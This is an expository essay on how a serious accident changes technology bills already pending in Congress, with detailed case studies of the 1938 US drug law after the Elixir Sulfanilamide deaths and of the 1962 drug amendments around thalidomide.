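# What happens to technology bills when the first serious accident comes before they pass

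## How an accident can change a pending bill

Legislatures are often already considering a bill on a technology when an accident involving that technology makes the news. For example, a senator introduced the bill that became the US food and drug law of 1938 in June 1933, but more than four years later no version of it had become law. In the autumn of 1937, a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed 105 people, 34 of them children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*. President Franklin Roosevelt signed the bill within nine months of the deaths. The signed version included a clause, absent from the earlier drafts, requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

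In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), the political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin call it a commonplace of their field that new regulatory laws follow crises, tragedies or scandals. They present the idea as an alternative to capture theory, which holds that industries shape regulation for their own benefit. Such accounts mostly explain why a law passed, rather than what happened to the text of a bill that already existed. That text matters to people who draft technology laws. If weak clauses written before an accident pass into law with the rest of the bill, a poor early draft can do lasting harm. If legislators discard the draft after the accident, early drafting does less harm but also less good.

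The *pre-accident draft* of a bill is its text on the day before the accident became public. Between that draft and the final law, a legislature can carry over, add or drop provisions. *Lock-in* occurs when a weak provision from the pre-accident draft survives into law and stays there for years. A *tightening bill* mainly puts new duties on an industry, while a *loosening bill* mainly removes or relaxes duties, or blocks others (such as state governments) from imposing them.

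### How a US bill moves

*Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress, describes how a bill moves through Congress. A member of the House or Senate introduces the bill, and it normally goes to the committee that handles the subject. Committees receive far more bills than they can work on, so a bill's progress depends largely on whether the chair picks it. The committee may hold a hearing, where agencies, companies and citizens' groups comment on the proposal. To send the bill onward, the committee holds a markup, a meeting where members propose changes and vote on them. They can replace the bill's entire text while keeping its number.

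In the House, leaders of the majority party largely decide what reaches the floor. Most bills that get there do so under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments and requires a two-thirds vote. In the Senate, the majority leader usually asks for unanimous consent to take up a bill, and a single senator can block the request by objecting. A senator can tell the party's leader beforehand that they intend to object, which is called a *hold*. Leaders can try to bypass a hold, but that may take 60 votes and several days of floor time, so they honor holds more often than not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Holds” in the Senate* (2017). Some senators use holds to kill a bill and others to bargain over its text.

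Both chambers must then pass identical wording. Usually the second chamber accepts what the first one sent. Otherwise the two can trade amendments or appoint a conference committee, in which members of both chambers negotiate a compromise that neither chamber may amend. The president then signs or vetoes the bill.

All of this has to happen inside a single two-year Congress. A pending bill survives recesses and the break between the first year and the second, but it dies if it has not passed when that Congress adjourns for the last time (Congressional Research Service, *Sessions, Adjournments, and Recesses of Congress*, 2016). The latest that can happen is noon on January 3 of an odd-numbered year. Congress now tends to use nearly all of its time. The Congressional Research Service's *Lame Duck Sessions of Congress, 1935-2024* finds that the post-election session ran into the new year in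 eight of the last nine Congresses. A sponsor who misses the deadline must introduce a new bill, as Senator Royal Copeland of New York had to do twice with the food and drug bill. A sponsor therefore has well over a year to work with after an accident in the spring of an odd-numbered year, but only a few weeks after one in November of an even-numbered year.

An accident can help a stalled bill past several obstacles. A committee chair who had ignored the bill now has a reason to schedule it, and a senator with a hold may have to defend the hold in public. But the fast procedures favor existing text. House members cannot rewrite a bill on the floor under suspension of the rules, and in the Senate a contentious addition can provoke an objection that blocks passage by unanimous consent. A bill rushed through after an accident therefore tends to pass much as its committee wrote it, or after its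 sponsors have removed whatever drew objections.

Parliamentary systems have fewer such sticking points. In Britain, one party can dominate both Parliament and the legislative process, so the government has less need to bargain over a bill it wants and can more easily avoid acting on one it doesn't want.

### Policy windows and focusing events

The standard account of why a stuck proposal suddenly moves comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transportation policy. *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) summarizes it. Kingdon described three streams that run more or less separately: problems that compete for attention, proposals that specialists refine over years, and politics, meaning the public mood, elections and the balance of power. He rejected the view that officials notice a problem,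 commission some options and choose the best. A *policy window* is a short period in which the three streams meet and a stuck proposal can pass.

In Kingdon's theory, a proposal usually has to exist before its problem gets attention, because attention shifts quickly and a workable proposal takes a long time to develop. Kingdon wrote that advocates "lie in wait" with their solutions, looking for a problem to attach them to. He also thought that most windows of opportunity close before anyone uses them. A ready draft is therefore close to a precondition for major change but far from a guarantee of it.

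An accident can open a policy window. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster*. Kingdon had used the term *focusing event* for disasters, powerful symbols and politicians' personal experiences. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) argues for limiting it to disasters, meaning sudden, harmful and unexpected events that happen at a particular time and place and are widely noticed. Birkland's earlier definition required that officials and the public learn of the event at the same time, which gives insiders no chance to manage the news.

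Birkland predicts that a focusing event, such as a disaster, can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but cannot guarantee a change in policy. Right after the event, people propose many causes and remedies, and the range narrows over time as the less practical ideas fall away. Supporters of change have to move quickly, while opponents can play for time because they know that attention will fade and the costs of acting will become more visible.

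### Two expectations about the text

One expectation is that the old text becomes law with its weaknesses intact. This follows from Kingdon's reasoning that when an accident creates a brief chance to pass a law, lawmakers have no time to design something new, so they use proposals that already exist. Birkland's example is the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The political right had wanted many, if not most, of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks did not start until more than a year after them and reported in 2004, so Congress passed the main laws long before it had an official account of what went wrong.

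A bill drafted before the accident is likely to contain concessions. Kingdon described a process of "softening", in which a proposal passes among researchers, congressional staff, interest groups and budget officials until enough of them accept it. Cairney and Zahariadis list the tests it must meet, among them technical feasibility, acceptable cost and a reasonable chance with elected officials, and they note that proposals are often slimmed down to meet the cost test. A clause that sponsors weakened to win over an opponent before the accident stays weak afterward. The opponent may have lost most of its bargaining power by then, but someone has to notice the clause and reopen it before attention moves on, or the weak version will be locked in.

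The rival expectation is that the accident discredits the bill, so lawmakers rewrite or abandon it. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones used the term *policy monopoly* for a stable situation in which a small group controls both how people understand an issue and which institutions deal with it, an idea that Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) restates. Baumgartner and Jones found that heavy attention is usually negative and tends to break up such monopolies. When that happens, a bill that an industry and one friendly committee worked out together faces scrutiny from people who had no part in writing it.

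After an accident, Birkland writes, some participants will present the event as a policy failure and argue that their own remedy would have prevented it or made it less harmful. That argument helps a pending bill whose clauses plausibly would have prevented the harm and hurts one whose clauses would have made no difference. It most hurts a bill that would loosen regulation, since its supporters must now explain why the industry needs fewer legal duties.

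An accident could also cause a bill to be abandoned by preventing a compromise that was near. Birkland suggests that vagueness about a problem gives politicians room to compromise, and that an event that made the causes plain might lead defenders of the status quo to resist change more strongly. He offers US mass shootings as a possible example.

These expectations can both hold within a single law. Legislators may add one clause in response to the accident and carry over the others without rereading them. What they add also depends on what they can pass. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, the public debated guns, violent entertainment, lax parenting and school funding. Congress legislated on tougher penalties for school shooters and on money for security and violence prevention, which were among the few options available to it.

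### Five outcomes

Bills that meet an accident, before or after passage, end up in one of five places.

| Outcome | What happens to the text | How it bears on the two expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Passed with little change | Almost every clause carries over | Supports the view that lawmakers use what lies ready |
| Passed with additions | The draft survives and gains clauses that answer the accident | Supports both, clause by clause |
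| Passed after losing its main aim | Minor clauses carry over and the central one drops out | Fits a discredited draft, but also one that opponents bargained down |
| Stalled | The session or Congress ends without a law | Fits a discredited draft, or a window that closed unused |
| Enacted before the accident and repaired later | The weak clause was already law when the accident came | Shows how long lock-in lasts and what ends it |

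A stalled bill spares the industry new duties if it would have tightened the rules, but keeps the old duties in force if it would have loosened them. People who worried about safety may count the second outcome as a success. A bill enacted before the accident is useful for comparison because it shows how many years passed before a weak clause was repaired, if it ever was.

### Comparing dated texts

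The evidence for these outcomes is in the bills themselves. An accident can become public well after it happens, so the baseline is the version of the bill that was current the day before the news came out. Sometimes there are two baselines, because the House and the Senate were working on different versions and the final law could draw on either. Comparing the final law with the baseline shows which provisions were carried over, added or dropped.

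*The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, which the law professor David Cavers wrote five months after the law passed, is an early model for tracing how a bill changed. It compares the new law with the statute it replaced, the original 1933 bill and the later versions. Cavers warned that a bare list of differences would not show a reader new to the subject how important they were, so he interpreted and appraised them as he went. This takes judgment, since a change of a few words can matter more than a new title. Cavers had helped to draft the 1933 bill, and he admitted that this made him biased.

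A difference between a bill's text before and after an accident does not prove that the accident caused the change, which may already have been under way in a committee substitute, a rival bill or an earlier Congress. Birkland discusses the example of the US nuclear industry, which was in decline before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, although many people believe the accident caused its collapse. Baumgartner and Jones found that the closed circle of officials who had promoted nuclear power had broken up by 1974, and that the civilian nuclear option was effectively dead by then. The accident may still have hastened the decline.

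Some influences, such as Senate holds, leave little trace in the texts. A 2011 Senate order required senators to publish their holds within two days of session, but a senator can also pass on an objection by telephone or in conversation, and it is unclear whether the order covers that. The lack of a published hold is therefore weak evidence that nobody was blocking a bill.

The choice of cases can also mislead, because people remember the accidents that led to laws and forget the bills that died. Birkland concedes that scholars who study fields prone to disaster may in effect be choosing cases by their results. He adds that nobody can know how much attention an event will get until its effects appear, so he looked at the two years after each event. It is safer to choose accidents for their suddenness, harm and publicity, whether or not a law followed, and to count the stalled bills too.

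The hardest thing to establish is whether a bill would have passed without the accident, as the 1938 law shows. The FDA, in *Part II* of its official history, credits the public outcry over the Elixir deaths with reshaping the drug provisions and propelling the bill through Congress. Cavers agreed about the drug provisions, calling the deaths "directly responsible" for an important new one. But he wrote that throughout the five years there was "seldom reason to doubt" that some new law would pass, and that the real fight was over how much of it would be left. Dated texts support the claim about the new provision, which first appears in a bill that Copeland introduced after the deaths. They cannot show whether Congress would have passed a law without the poisoning.

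## The 1938 US drug law and the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths

### The 1906 Act

Copeland's bill was meant to replace the Food and Drugs Act of 1906, which barred adulterated or misbranded food and drugs from interstate trade. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then part of the Department of Agriculture, enforced the Act by policing goods already on the market. When it found a violation, the government could prosecute the maker or seek a court order to seize the goods.

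Under the Act, a drug counted as adulterated only if it fell below the strength or purity its maker claimed, or below the standard in one of two official drug handbooks. A maker could avoid the handbook standard by printing a different one on the package. Cavers explains that the FDA could not stop the sale of a lethal drug that met its own standard and carried no false label.

False cures were also hard to attack. A 1912 amendment required the government to prove that a claim to cure disease was both false and fraudulent, so a seller who sincerely believed in a useless remedy was safe. The government spent ten years and $75,000 getting tuberculosis claims off the label of a product that had started out as a horse liniment.

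The Act did not cover cosmetics, medical devices or advertising. In *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug*, the historian Junod (2018) describes a laxative called Crazy Water Crystals, whose owner lost in court at least 13 times and then moved the health claims from the package to the radio. Makers had to declare a dozen listed substances on their labels, such as morphine and alcohol, and little else. The industry lawyer James Hoge wrote in *An Appraisal of the New Drug and Cosmetic Legislation* that "silence brought immunity."

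### Five bills in four years

The effort to replace the 1906 Act began in early 1933. According to Junod, the FDA's chief, Walter Campbell, went to see the new Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, Rexford Tugwell, about a letter on lead arsenate, an insecticide that left poisonous residues on fruit. Campbell also described the Act's other problems and left with permission to draft a new one.

Cavers joined the drafting group, which started work that March on revising the law while keeping the FDA as a policing agency. He thought a licensing system would have protected consumers much better, but that Congress would not have accepted one and the science might not have been ready. So none of the five bills that Copeland introduced from 1933 to early 1937 required companies to clear new drugs with the government before selling them.

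The drafters also hurried to get a bill into Congress before the special session of 1933 ended, so they asked the drug and food trades for opinions without showing them any text. Cavers later judged this a mistake, because it created suspicion that never went away and because the drafters could have made some of their later concessions before the fight began. The chairs of both agriculture committees said they could not take the bill. Copeland introduced it on June 12, 1933, and later admitted he had not read all of it.

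| Version | Main changes | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| S. 1944, June 1933 | The strictest text. The FDA would control advertising, drug labels would list ingredients and amounts, and the government could set several quality grades for food | Hearings in December 1933, then a rewrite |
| S. 2000, January 1934 | Lost the amounts of ingredients on drug labels and the minimum fine. Gained expert committees that had to approve some regulations | Replaced within weeks |
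| S. 2800, early 1934 | Lost the food grades, apart from one minimum standard, and the ingredient lists for drugs | An hour of Senate debate in May 1934 |
| S. 5, 1935 | Regained a list of active ingredients. Lost most of the power to seize a mislabeled drug in many places at once, and the duty to say when a remedy only eased symptoms | Passed both chambers in different forms and died in June 1936 |
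| S. 5, 1937 | Regained some seizure power and required the amounts of 19 risky ingredients. Lost the rule that a cure claim was false if medical opinion generally agreed against it | Passed the Senate on March 9, 1937, and waited in a House committee |

Almost every member of the House had a food, drug or publishing business in their district, and each trade fought the clauses that affected it. Magazine publishers opposed food grades because shoppers who relied on them would pay less attention to advertised brands. Their opposition fell sharply once Copeland dropped the grades. Makers of packaged remedies, organized in the Proprietary Association, fought the ingredient lists and the seizure power. Apple growers wanted courts to be able to overrule the government's limits on insecticide residues.

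Other critics wanted a stronger bill. Consumers' Research, a militant consumer group, called the second version "emasculated". Cavers rejects the charge and thinks it hurt the bill, because it led liberal groups to give up and do little to stop the much worse cuts that followed. The national women's organizations kept supporting the bill and worked harder.

The Senate made the most damaging change to the bill in 1935. When the FDA thought a product was dangerous or grossly fraudulent, it would seize stocks in many places at once, which forced the maker to defend many court cases far from home. Senator Josiah Bailey of North Carolina, home of the Vick Chemical Company, proposed allowing only one seizure of a misbranded product unless it was "imminently dangerous to health". The Senate agreed by 44 votes to 29. Cavers gives the example of a worthless influenza remedy sold during an epidemic.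 The FDA could have seized one shipment, but would then have had to wait months for a court judgment before seizing the rest.

The bill failed in 1936 because the House and Senate could not agree on who should regulate advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) already policed false advertising as a form of unfair competition, usually by ordering the advertiser to stop, and it did not want to share that work with the FDA. After 40 minutes of debate, the House passed a version that left advertising with the FTC, but negotiators from the House and Senate could not reach a deal. Copeland then offered to give the FDA authority over only the advertising that affected health. The House rejected this by 190 votes to 70 on the evening of June 20, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

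Cavers was unsure whether the strict first draft had been wise, since a milder bill might have met less resistance and ended up as a stronger law. But he was certain that opponents would also have weakened a bill that began with the terms Congress finally enacted. Over five years, industries came to accept clauses that had horrified them in 1933.

### The untested solvent

Sulfanilamide was a new and highly effective drug for streptococcal infections, sold as a tablet or powder. In June 1937 a salesman for the S.E. Massengill Company of Bristol, Tennessee, reported that customers in the South wanted it as a liquid. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine 1981), the company's chief chemist, Harold Watkins, found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory checked the mixture for flavor, appearance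 and fragrance, but nobody tested whether it was toxic, and no law required the company to do so. The company sent out the first of 633 shipments in early September.

On October 11 the American Medical Association heard from doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, that patients were dying. Its laboratory identified the solvent as the poison, and the association warned the public through newspapers and radio. The FDA learned of the deaths three days later from a New York doctor. It put almost all of its 239 field inspectors and chemists on the search for the elixir, and they recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons. Junod cites estimates that the whole batch could have killed more than 4,000 people. Cavers, writing in late 1938, put the toll at 73 or more. Later counts are higher, with 105 in The Scientist and 107 in Junod's account.

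The FDA's legal ground for all 25 of its seizures was the product's name. An "elixir" was by definition an alcoholic solution, and this one contained no alcohol, so the label was false. Ballentine writes that the FDA would have had no authority to recover the product if Massengill had called it a "solution". The company paid a $26,000 fine for mislabeling, the largest under the 1906 Act. Its owner said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part."

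The bill waiting in the House would have given the FDA better legal grounds to act. All of Copeland's versions had banned drugs that were dangerous when used as the label directed, but officials could have enforced that ban only after someone discovered the danger. Cavers thought it quite possible that the deaths would have occurred even if Congress had already passed any of the earlier bills, including the strict 1933 bill.

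### The pending draft and the final Act

Congress was out of session when the deaths became public, so the pre-accident draft is the version of S. 5 that the Senate passed in March. The next table compares it with the Act that Roosevelt signed on June 25, 1938.

| Subject | S. 5 in September 1937 | The Act of June 1938 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs dangerous when used as labeled | Banned | Banned | Carried over |
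| False claims to cure disease | Illegal without proof of fraud | Illegal without proof of fraud | Carried over |
| Cosmetics and medical devices | Covered | Covered | Carried over |
| Amounts of 19 risky ingredients | On the label | On the label | Carried over |
| Seizing a misbranded product in many places | Restricted | Restricted, with wider exceptions | Carried over, made stronger |
| New drugs | No review before sale | Application to the government before sale | Added |
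| Labels that leave out important facts | No general rule | Can count as misleading | Added |
| Court challenges to regulations | No special procedure | Special procedure | Added |
| Advertising | Under the FDA | Left to the FTC | Dropped |

Congress wrote the new-drug section in response to the deaths. In the short special session that autumn, Copeland introduced a separate bill, S. 3073. It would have barred any drug not generally recognized as safe from interstate trade unless its packer held a notice from the Secretary of Agriculture finding it "not unsafe for use". Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced a fuller version in the House. The House committee included Chapman's text, with small changes, in S. 5 when it reported the bill in the spring of 1938.

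Under the final section, a company had to file an application before it sold a new drug. The application had to include:

- full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety;
- its components and composition;
- a description of how the company made it and controlled its quality;
- samples, if the government asked for them, and the proposed labeling.

The Secretary could refuse the application after a hearing if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, or if the manufacturing was poor. If the Secretary did nothing, the application took effect after 60 days. The Secretary could extend this to 180 days when officials needed more time. A company could appeal a refusal to a federal court, and the Secretary could suspend a drug later if new evidence showed that it was unsafe.

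The FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* describes the law's requirement as *premarket approval*, a rule that a product may not be sold until a regulator has cleared it. Copeland's separate bill, the first response to the accident, fits that description better than the law passed eight months later. It required a positive finding before sales could begin, whereas the Act let a company start selling if the government missed a deadline.

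The other two additions had little to do with the deaths, although both entered the bill after them. The clause on omitted facts first appeared in the food and drug bill in April 1938, but the same House committee had put a comparable clause into an advertising bill in 1937, before any of the elixir shipped. The drug bill's clause was meant mainly to replace the test of medical opinion that the Senate had dropped, since a label could now count as misleading if it left out that most doctors rejected its claims.

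The court procedure was a concession to the apple growers. The House committee's version let any of more than 80 federal district courts block a regulation nationwide. Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace wrote that keeping the 1906 Act would be better than passing the bill with this procedure. The House passed the bill anyway on June 1, 1938, nearly eight months after the poisonings became public. Negotiators from the two chambers then revised the procedure enough to remove most of the objections.

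The effort to give drug advertising to the FTC instead of the FDA also began before the deaths. Clarence Lea of California, who chaired the House committee, favored the FTC. Before Congress adjourned in August 1937, his committee added special rules on food, drug and cosmetic advertising to a Senate bill that strengthened the FTC's general powers, and reported the bill. When the House debated it in January 1938, supporters of the FDA tried to add civil penalties of up to $5,000. Lea opposed the penalties after consulting the FTC, which did not want them. When the final version reached the Senate in March, Copeland conceded that the House would never give drug advertising to the FDA. The resulting Wheeler-Lea Act made a false advertisement a crime only if the product could injure health or the advertiser intended to deceive.

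### The tragedy account

Medical histories often explain the 1938 law simply as a response to the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. According to *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug* (1995), for example, Congress passed it "in reaction to this calamity". In *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, Carpenter and Sin use the Act to examine this kind of explanation. They quote the political scientist Lawrence Rothenberg's version, in which a dramatic event arouses public opinion and the outcry pushes officials to regulate, and they trace the idea back at least to Marver Bernstein and Anthony Downs. The idea covers very different events, including books by journalists, sudden disasters such as the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, and slow epidemics such as the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide.

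Carpenter and Sin drew on sources including Copeland's papers, the records of the FDA and the American Medical Association, the files of the committees that handled the bill, and the hearings of 1933, 1934 and 1935, rather than relying on the retellings. The hearings all took place before the poisoning, so they show what people already wanted from the law.

The steady pressure for the bill came from organized women's groups, which had been working on it since 1933, although the tragedy account implies that it came from the public. People did react to the deaths. Ballentine quotes a mother who begged Roosevelt to stop the sale of such drugs, and both houses of Congress asked the Department of Agriculture for a report. But Cavers insists that the bill itself never attracted wide public attention. The *New York Times* seems to have put it on the front page only once in five years, in a story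 about a disturbance in the Senate galleries. Five months after Roosevelt signed the Act, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had happened to the bill.

Congress does not seem to have rushed the bill either. The House took no action on S. 5 in the special session that followed the deaths, and its committee did not report the bill until April 1938. Ballentine writes that most of the arguments had been settled by 1937 and that the bill was merely stalled. That seems inconsistent with the House votes on advertising and apples, which the industries' allies won months after the deaths. The accident may have made it harder to let the whole bill die again, but opponents could still win on clauses unrelated to the poisoning.

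An earlier poisoning shows that deaths and injuries alone do not produce a law. In 1930, during Prohibition, contaminated "jake", a ginger extract high in alcohol, damaged the nerves of thousands of Americans who drank it. According to *Worms and Germs, Drink and Dementia*, an association of victims claimed 30,000 members and sought federal compensation without success, and public policy did not change. Neighbors, and even some of the victims, blamed the drinkers. The elixir's victims were much harder to blame, since many were children and most had taken the medicine on a doctor's prescription. Congress also had no bill before it to replace the 1906 Act in 1930, but in 1937 it had one that had already passed the Senate.

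The FDA helped turn the elixir deaths into an argument for a new law, when they could have been seen as the fault of one careless company. AIHP, the American Institute of the History of Pharmacy, finds that most articles in the pharmacy trade press blamed either doctors or manufacturers. Campbell blamed the law, complaining in a public statement of having to act on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". The statement also cited earlier deaths from the drug dinitrophenol, the rheumatism remedy cinchophen, and thyroid and radium preparations. Campbell argued that more deaths would follow until Congress passed a comprehensive law requiring medicines to be safe when used as directed.

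That was close to what the pending bill already provided. Campbell was using the deaths to argue for a bill that, on Cavers's reading, might not have prevented them. Birkland expects advocates to do this after a disaster. It also helps explain why the result was a new section inside the old bill. The FDA needed to use the disaster as an argument for the whole bill, and the sponsors had to add something that would have stopped Massengill.

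The campaign for the bill may also have included a planted rumor. Junod found the story in the papers of Ruth Lamb, the FDA's education officer, whose book on dangerous products had won the bill support among women's groups. When the bill seemed to stall near the end, a rumor spread that Shirley Temple might play a poisoned child in a film about the elixir. Lamb hinted that someone had planted it to put pressure on Congress. Junod presents this as interesting speculation, and it is weak evidence for anything beyond how supporters remembered the fight.

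The new section mattered most to the FDA's later power. *Reputation and Power* (Carpenter, 2007) draws a crucial distinction between controlling products before and after they reach the market. Many agencies can punish a company or remove its product, but very few can keep the product off the market. Carpenter argues that this veto gave the FDA influence over research, advertising and medical practice far beyond what its budget would suggest. The drafters of 1933 had kept the FDA as a policing agency and proposed no licensing of drugs. Five years later, a form of licensing for new drugs passed the Senate as a separate bill without debate.

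The common account is right about one section of the Act but misleading about the rest. Most of the Act came from a bill that its sponsors had been bargaining over since 1933, and the biggest change against the FDA was already under way before the deaths. It is uncertain whether S. 5 would have passed in 1938 without the deaths. Copeland had the Senate's support and the deaths gave the House another reason to act, but a similar bill had collapsed over advertising in 1936. By March 1938 the Wheeler-Lea Act had settled that dispute in the FTC's favor, which also made it easier for the House to pass the rest of the bill.

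### Weaknesses that lasted

The most serious gap in the Act was that a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, not that it worked. Congress began requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962, in amendments that also ended the automatic approval of drugs when the FDA missed its deadline.

This gap is not quite a case of lock-in, because the pre-accident draft had no review of new drugs. Congress added the review after the elixir had poisoned people, so it covered poisonous drugs. Drugs that were useless but not poisonous posed a different danger, which Cavers had illustrated with Banbar, a weed extract sold to diabetics in place of insulin. The Act left that danger to the rules on false labels. The Senate had removed the test of medical opinion from those rules before the poisoning, and Congress did not restore it. That loss was locked in, although the clause on omitted facts partly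 made up for it.

The law mentioned only safety, but the FDA interpreted this as requiring it to weigh a drug's dangers against its benefits, so in practice it did consider whether drugs worked. A Cato Institute article on drug regulation quotes Commissioner George Larrick, who told Congress in 1964 that the agency could not have used the dictionary meaning of "safety", because it would then have had to ban insulin and nitroglycerin.

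The section also exempted drugs that qualified experts were still testing. As a result, according to the Cato article, companies could run trials on people with practically no supervision from the FDA or anyone else. Drugs already on the market under the 1906 Act were exempt too, as long as their makers kept recommending them for the same uses.

More recently, *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* argued that lawmakers added the testing requirement "in haste" and so committed drug development to animal studies, which often predict human reactions poorly. "In haste" is fair, since the requirement was a new idea added to a five-year-old bill within a few months. But the section as Cavers summarizes it required adequate tests of safety and did not specify animals, so the reliance on them probably comes more from how regulators and companies applied it.

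The House had put drug advertising under the FTC, and all of it stayed there until 1962, when Congress gave the FDA control over prescription drug advertising. The FTC still polices advertisements for over-the-counter medicines.

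## The 1962 US drug amendments and thalidomide

In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked, a requirement missing from its 1938 law. Once again an accident came while a bill was pending. The bill was originally aimed at high drug prices. The accident was a wave of birth defects caused by the sedative thalidomide, which had nothing to do with whether drugs worked.

### Kefauver's hearings and S. 1552

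Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee chaired the Senate's Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly. He turned to prescription drugs in 1959, after looking into steel prices. Wilkening (2019) writes that Kefauver found US drug prices 1.8 to 3 times higher than elsewhere and blamed patent law. Many countries allowed patents only on the process for making a drug. The United States allowed them on the molecule itself, so a company could get a new patent by changing a molecule slightly, even if the change did not benefit patients.

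The hearings also turned up a great deal of misleading advertising to doctors. Winton Rankin, then assistant to the FDA's commissioner, later told the historian Richard McFadyen that the agency knew companies lied to doctors but assumed doctors were too smart to be misled, until Kefauver's hearings showed otherwise (National Library of Medicine, *Winton Rankin*, 1974). In an article defending such investigations, Kefauver argued that nobody could draft a meaningful bill before the facts were known.

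Kefauver introduced S. 1552 in April 1961, with the title Drug Industry Antitrust Act. Its price provisions went after patents in two ways:

- *Compulsory licensing.* After three years, the owner of a drug patent would have to let qualified competitors make the drug in return for a royalty.
- *No patents for trivial variants.* A company could not patent a modified drug, or a combination of old ones, unless the government found that the change had a medical benefit.

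The rest of the bill would have licensed drug companies, required the FDA to certify that new drugs were effective, and put FDA warnings into advertisements sent to doctors, according to the catalogue entry for the hearings of the Senate Subcommittee on Antitrust and Monopoly (1961). These provisions also supported the campaign for lower prices, because a doctor who trusted every licensed manufacturer could prescribe a drug by its generic name and let the pharmacist supply a cheaper version.

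Kefauver did not invent most of the drug provisions. Theodore Ellenbogen drafted food and drug bills as a lawyer at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW), which included the FDA. In the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), he insisted that HEW had been planning such changes long before Kefauver proposed them. The files partly support him. On July 1, 1960, HEW sent the House a draft with four provisions: wider factory inspections, records and reports of adverse reactions, a rule against poor manufacturing controls, and government testing of every batch of every antibiotic. It did not require proof of effectiveness, because the Secretary expected to need a few more days to decide on that. Kefauver had introduced an earlier drug bill two weeks before HEW sent its draft, and Ellenbogen conceded that the senator might have hurried HEW along.

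Before drafting his bill, Kefauver also visited the FDA's commissioner, George Larrick, and asked what the agency wanted in it. The FDA gave him its suggestions, but Rankin, who was at the meeting, summed up the attitude as "Let's humor the gentleman and he'll go away eventually." The agency did not expect its suggestions to become law, since Kefauver's subcommittee did not normally handle food and drug bills.

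### The bargaining of June 1962

Kefauver's subcommittee approved a revised bill on March 8, 1962, with the patent provisions still in it. The full Judiciary Committee, under James Eastland of Mississippi, sent it to its patents subcommittee, which held back two of the three patent provisions and proposed changes to the third. That provision would have required companies to file their patent agreements with the government.

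Eastland later explained these decisions in a speech to the Senate (Congressional Record, August 23, 1962). The committee had heard testimony that compulsory licensing would seriously weaken the incentive to do research. It thought the new test for patents raised too many technical questions, and it preferred to deal with patent agreements in a bill covering all industries.

President John F. Kennedy did not fight for the patent provisions. In April, three months before most Americans had heard of thalidomide, Kennedy (1962) wrote in *Letter to Senator Eastland on Pending Legislation Relating to Drug Marketing* that compulsory licensing needed further study and that he hoped this would not delay the rest of the bill. He also asked for several additions, including a duty to report adverse effects and a power to withdraw approval from a drug when there was substantial doubt about its safety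 or effectiveness.

Wilbur Cohen, the HEW official in charge of legislation, negotiated for the administration. In the National Library of Medicine's *Wilbur J. Cohen* (1974), he recalls Kennedy asking him to work out a compromise with Kefauver on patents, perhaps by changing the number of years. Cohen replied that he would not do it unless the president ordered him to. Kefauver's agreement was easy to get, but it would not win over Everett Dirksen of Illinois or Roman Hruska of Nebraska, the Republicans who opposed the bill, or Eastland.

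So Cohen negotiated with a lawyer for the committee's Republicans and with Lloyd Cutler, a lawyer for the drug industry, in a room next to Eastland's office. Eastland had promised to support whatever they agreed on. The talks, including a meeting on June 8 that Kefauver later called "secret", produced 12 amendments. Ellenbogen says HEW had asked Eastland to invite Kefauver, but Eastland did not.

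Dirksen then offered the amendments at a closed committee meeting. Kefauver, who had never seen them, telephoned Cohen, got a confused answer, and went to the Senate floor to denounce the meeting. Later that month HEW's Secretary, Abraham Ribicoff, told a House committee that the department did not support the amendments. Eleven years later Cohen, who had helped write them, could not explain the department's position, though he suspected Kefauver had put pressure on someone. With the sponsor, the committee and the administration at odds and the congressional session running out, the bill looked likely to die.

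Cohen described the private talks as the normal way to find votes. He said Kefauver and his chief economist, John Blair, would not compromise, so someone had to learn what their opponents would accept. Cohen was defending his own conduct, but the committee did continue with the bill and sent a version to the full Senate on July 19.

### Thalidomide reaches the newspapers

The German company Chemie-Grünenthal began selling thalidomide in the late 1950s as a sedative, and doctors soon gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* reports that companies sold it in 46 countries and advertised it as completely safe until it was banned in November 1961. Thousands of children were born with missing or shortened limbs.

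In the United States, the William S. Merrell Company had applied to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who reviewed the application, refused to approve it. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development* (2012), she found that the safety data were insufficient and contained more anecdotes than clinical evidence. Rankin remembered that the company put her under "terrific pressure". The 1938 law's rule of automatic approval made her position harder.

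The *Washington Post* told Kelsey's story on July 15, 1962. The public then learned that Merrell had already given thalidomide to about 1,200 American doctors, some of whom treated pregnant women. The FDA had not known this and launched a campaign to recover the pills nationwide. Kennedy warned at a press conference that people might still have the drug in their medicine cabinets. The FDA links 17 births of deformed infants in the United States to thalidomide.

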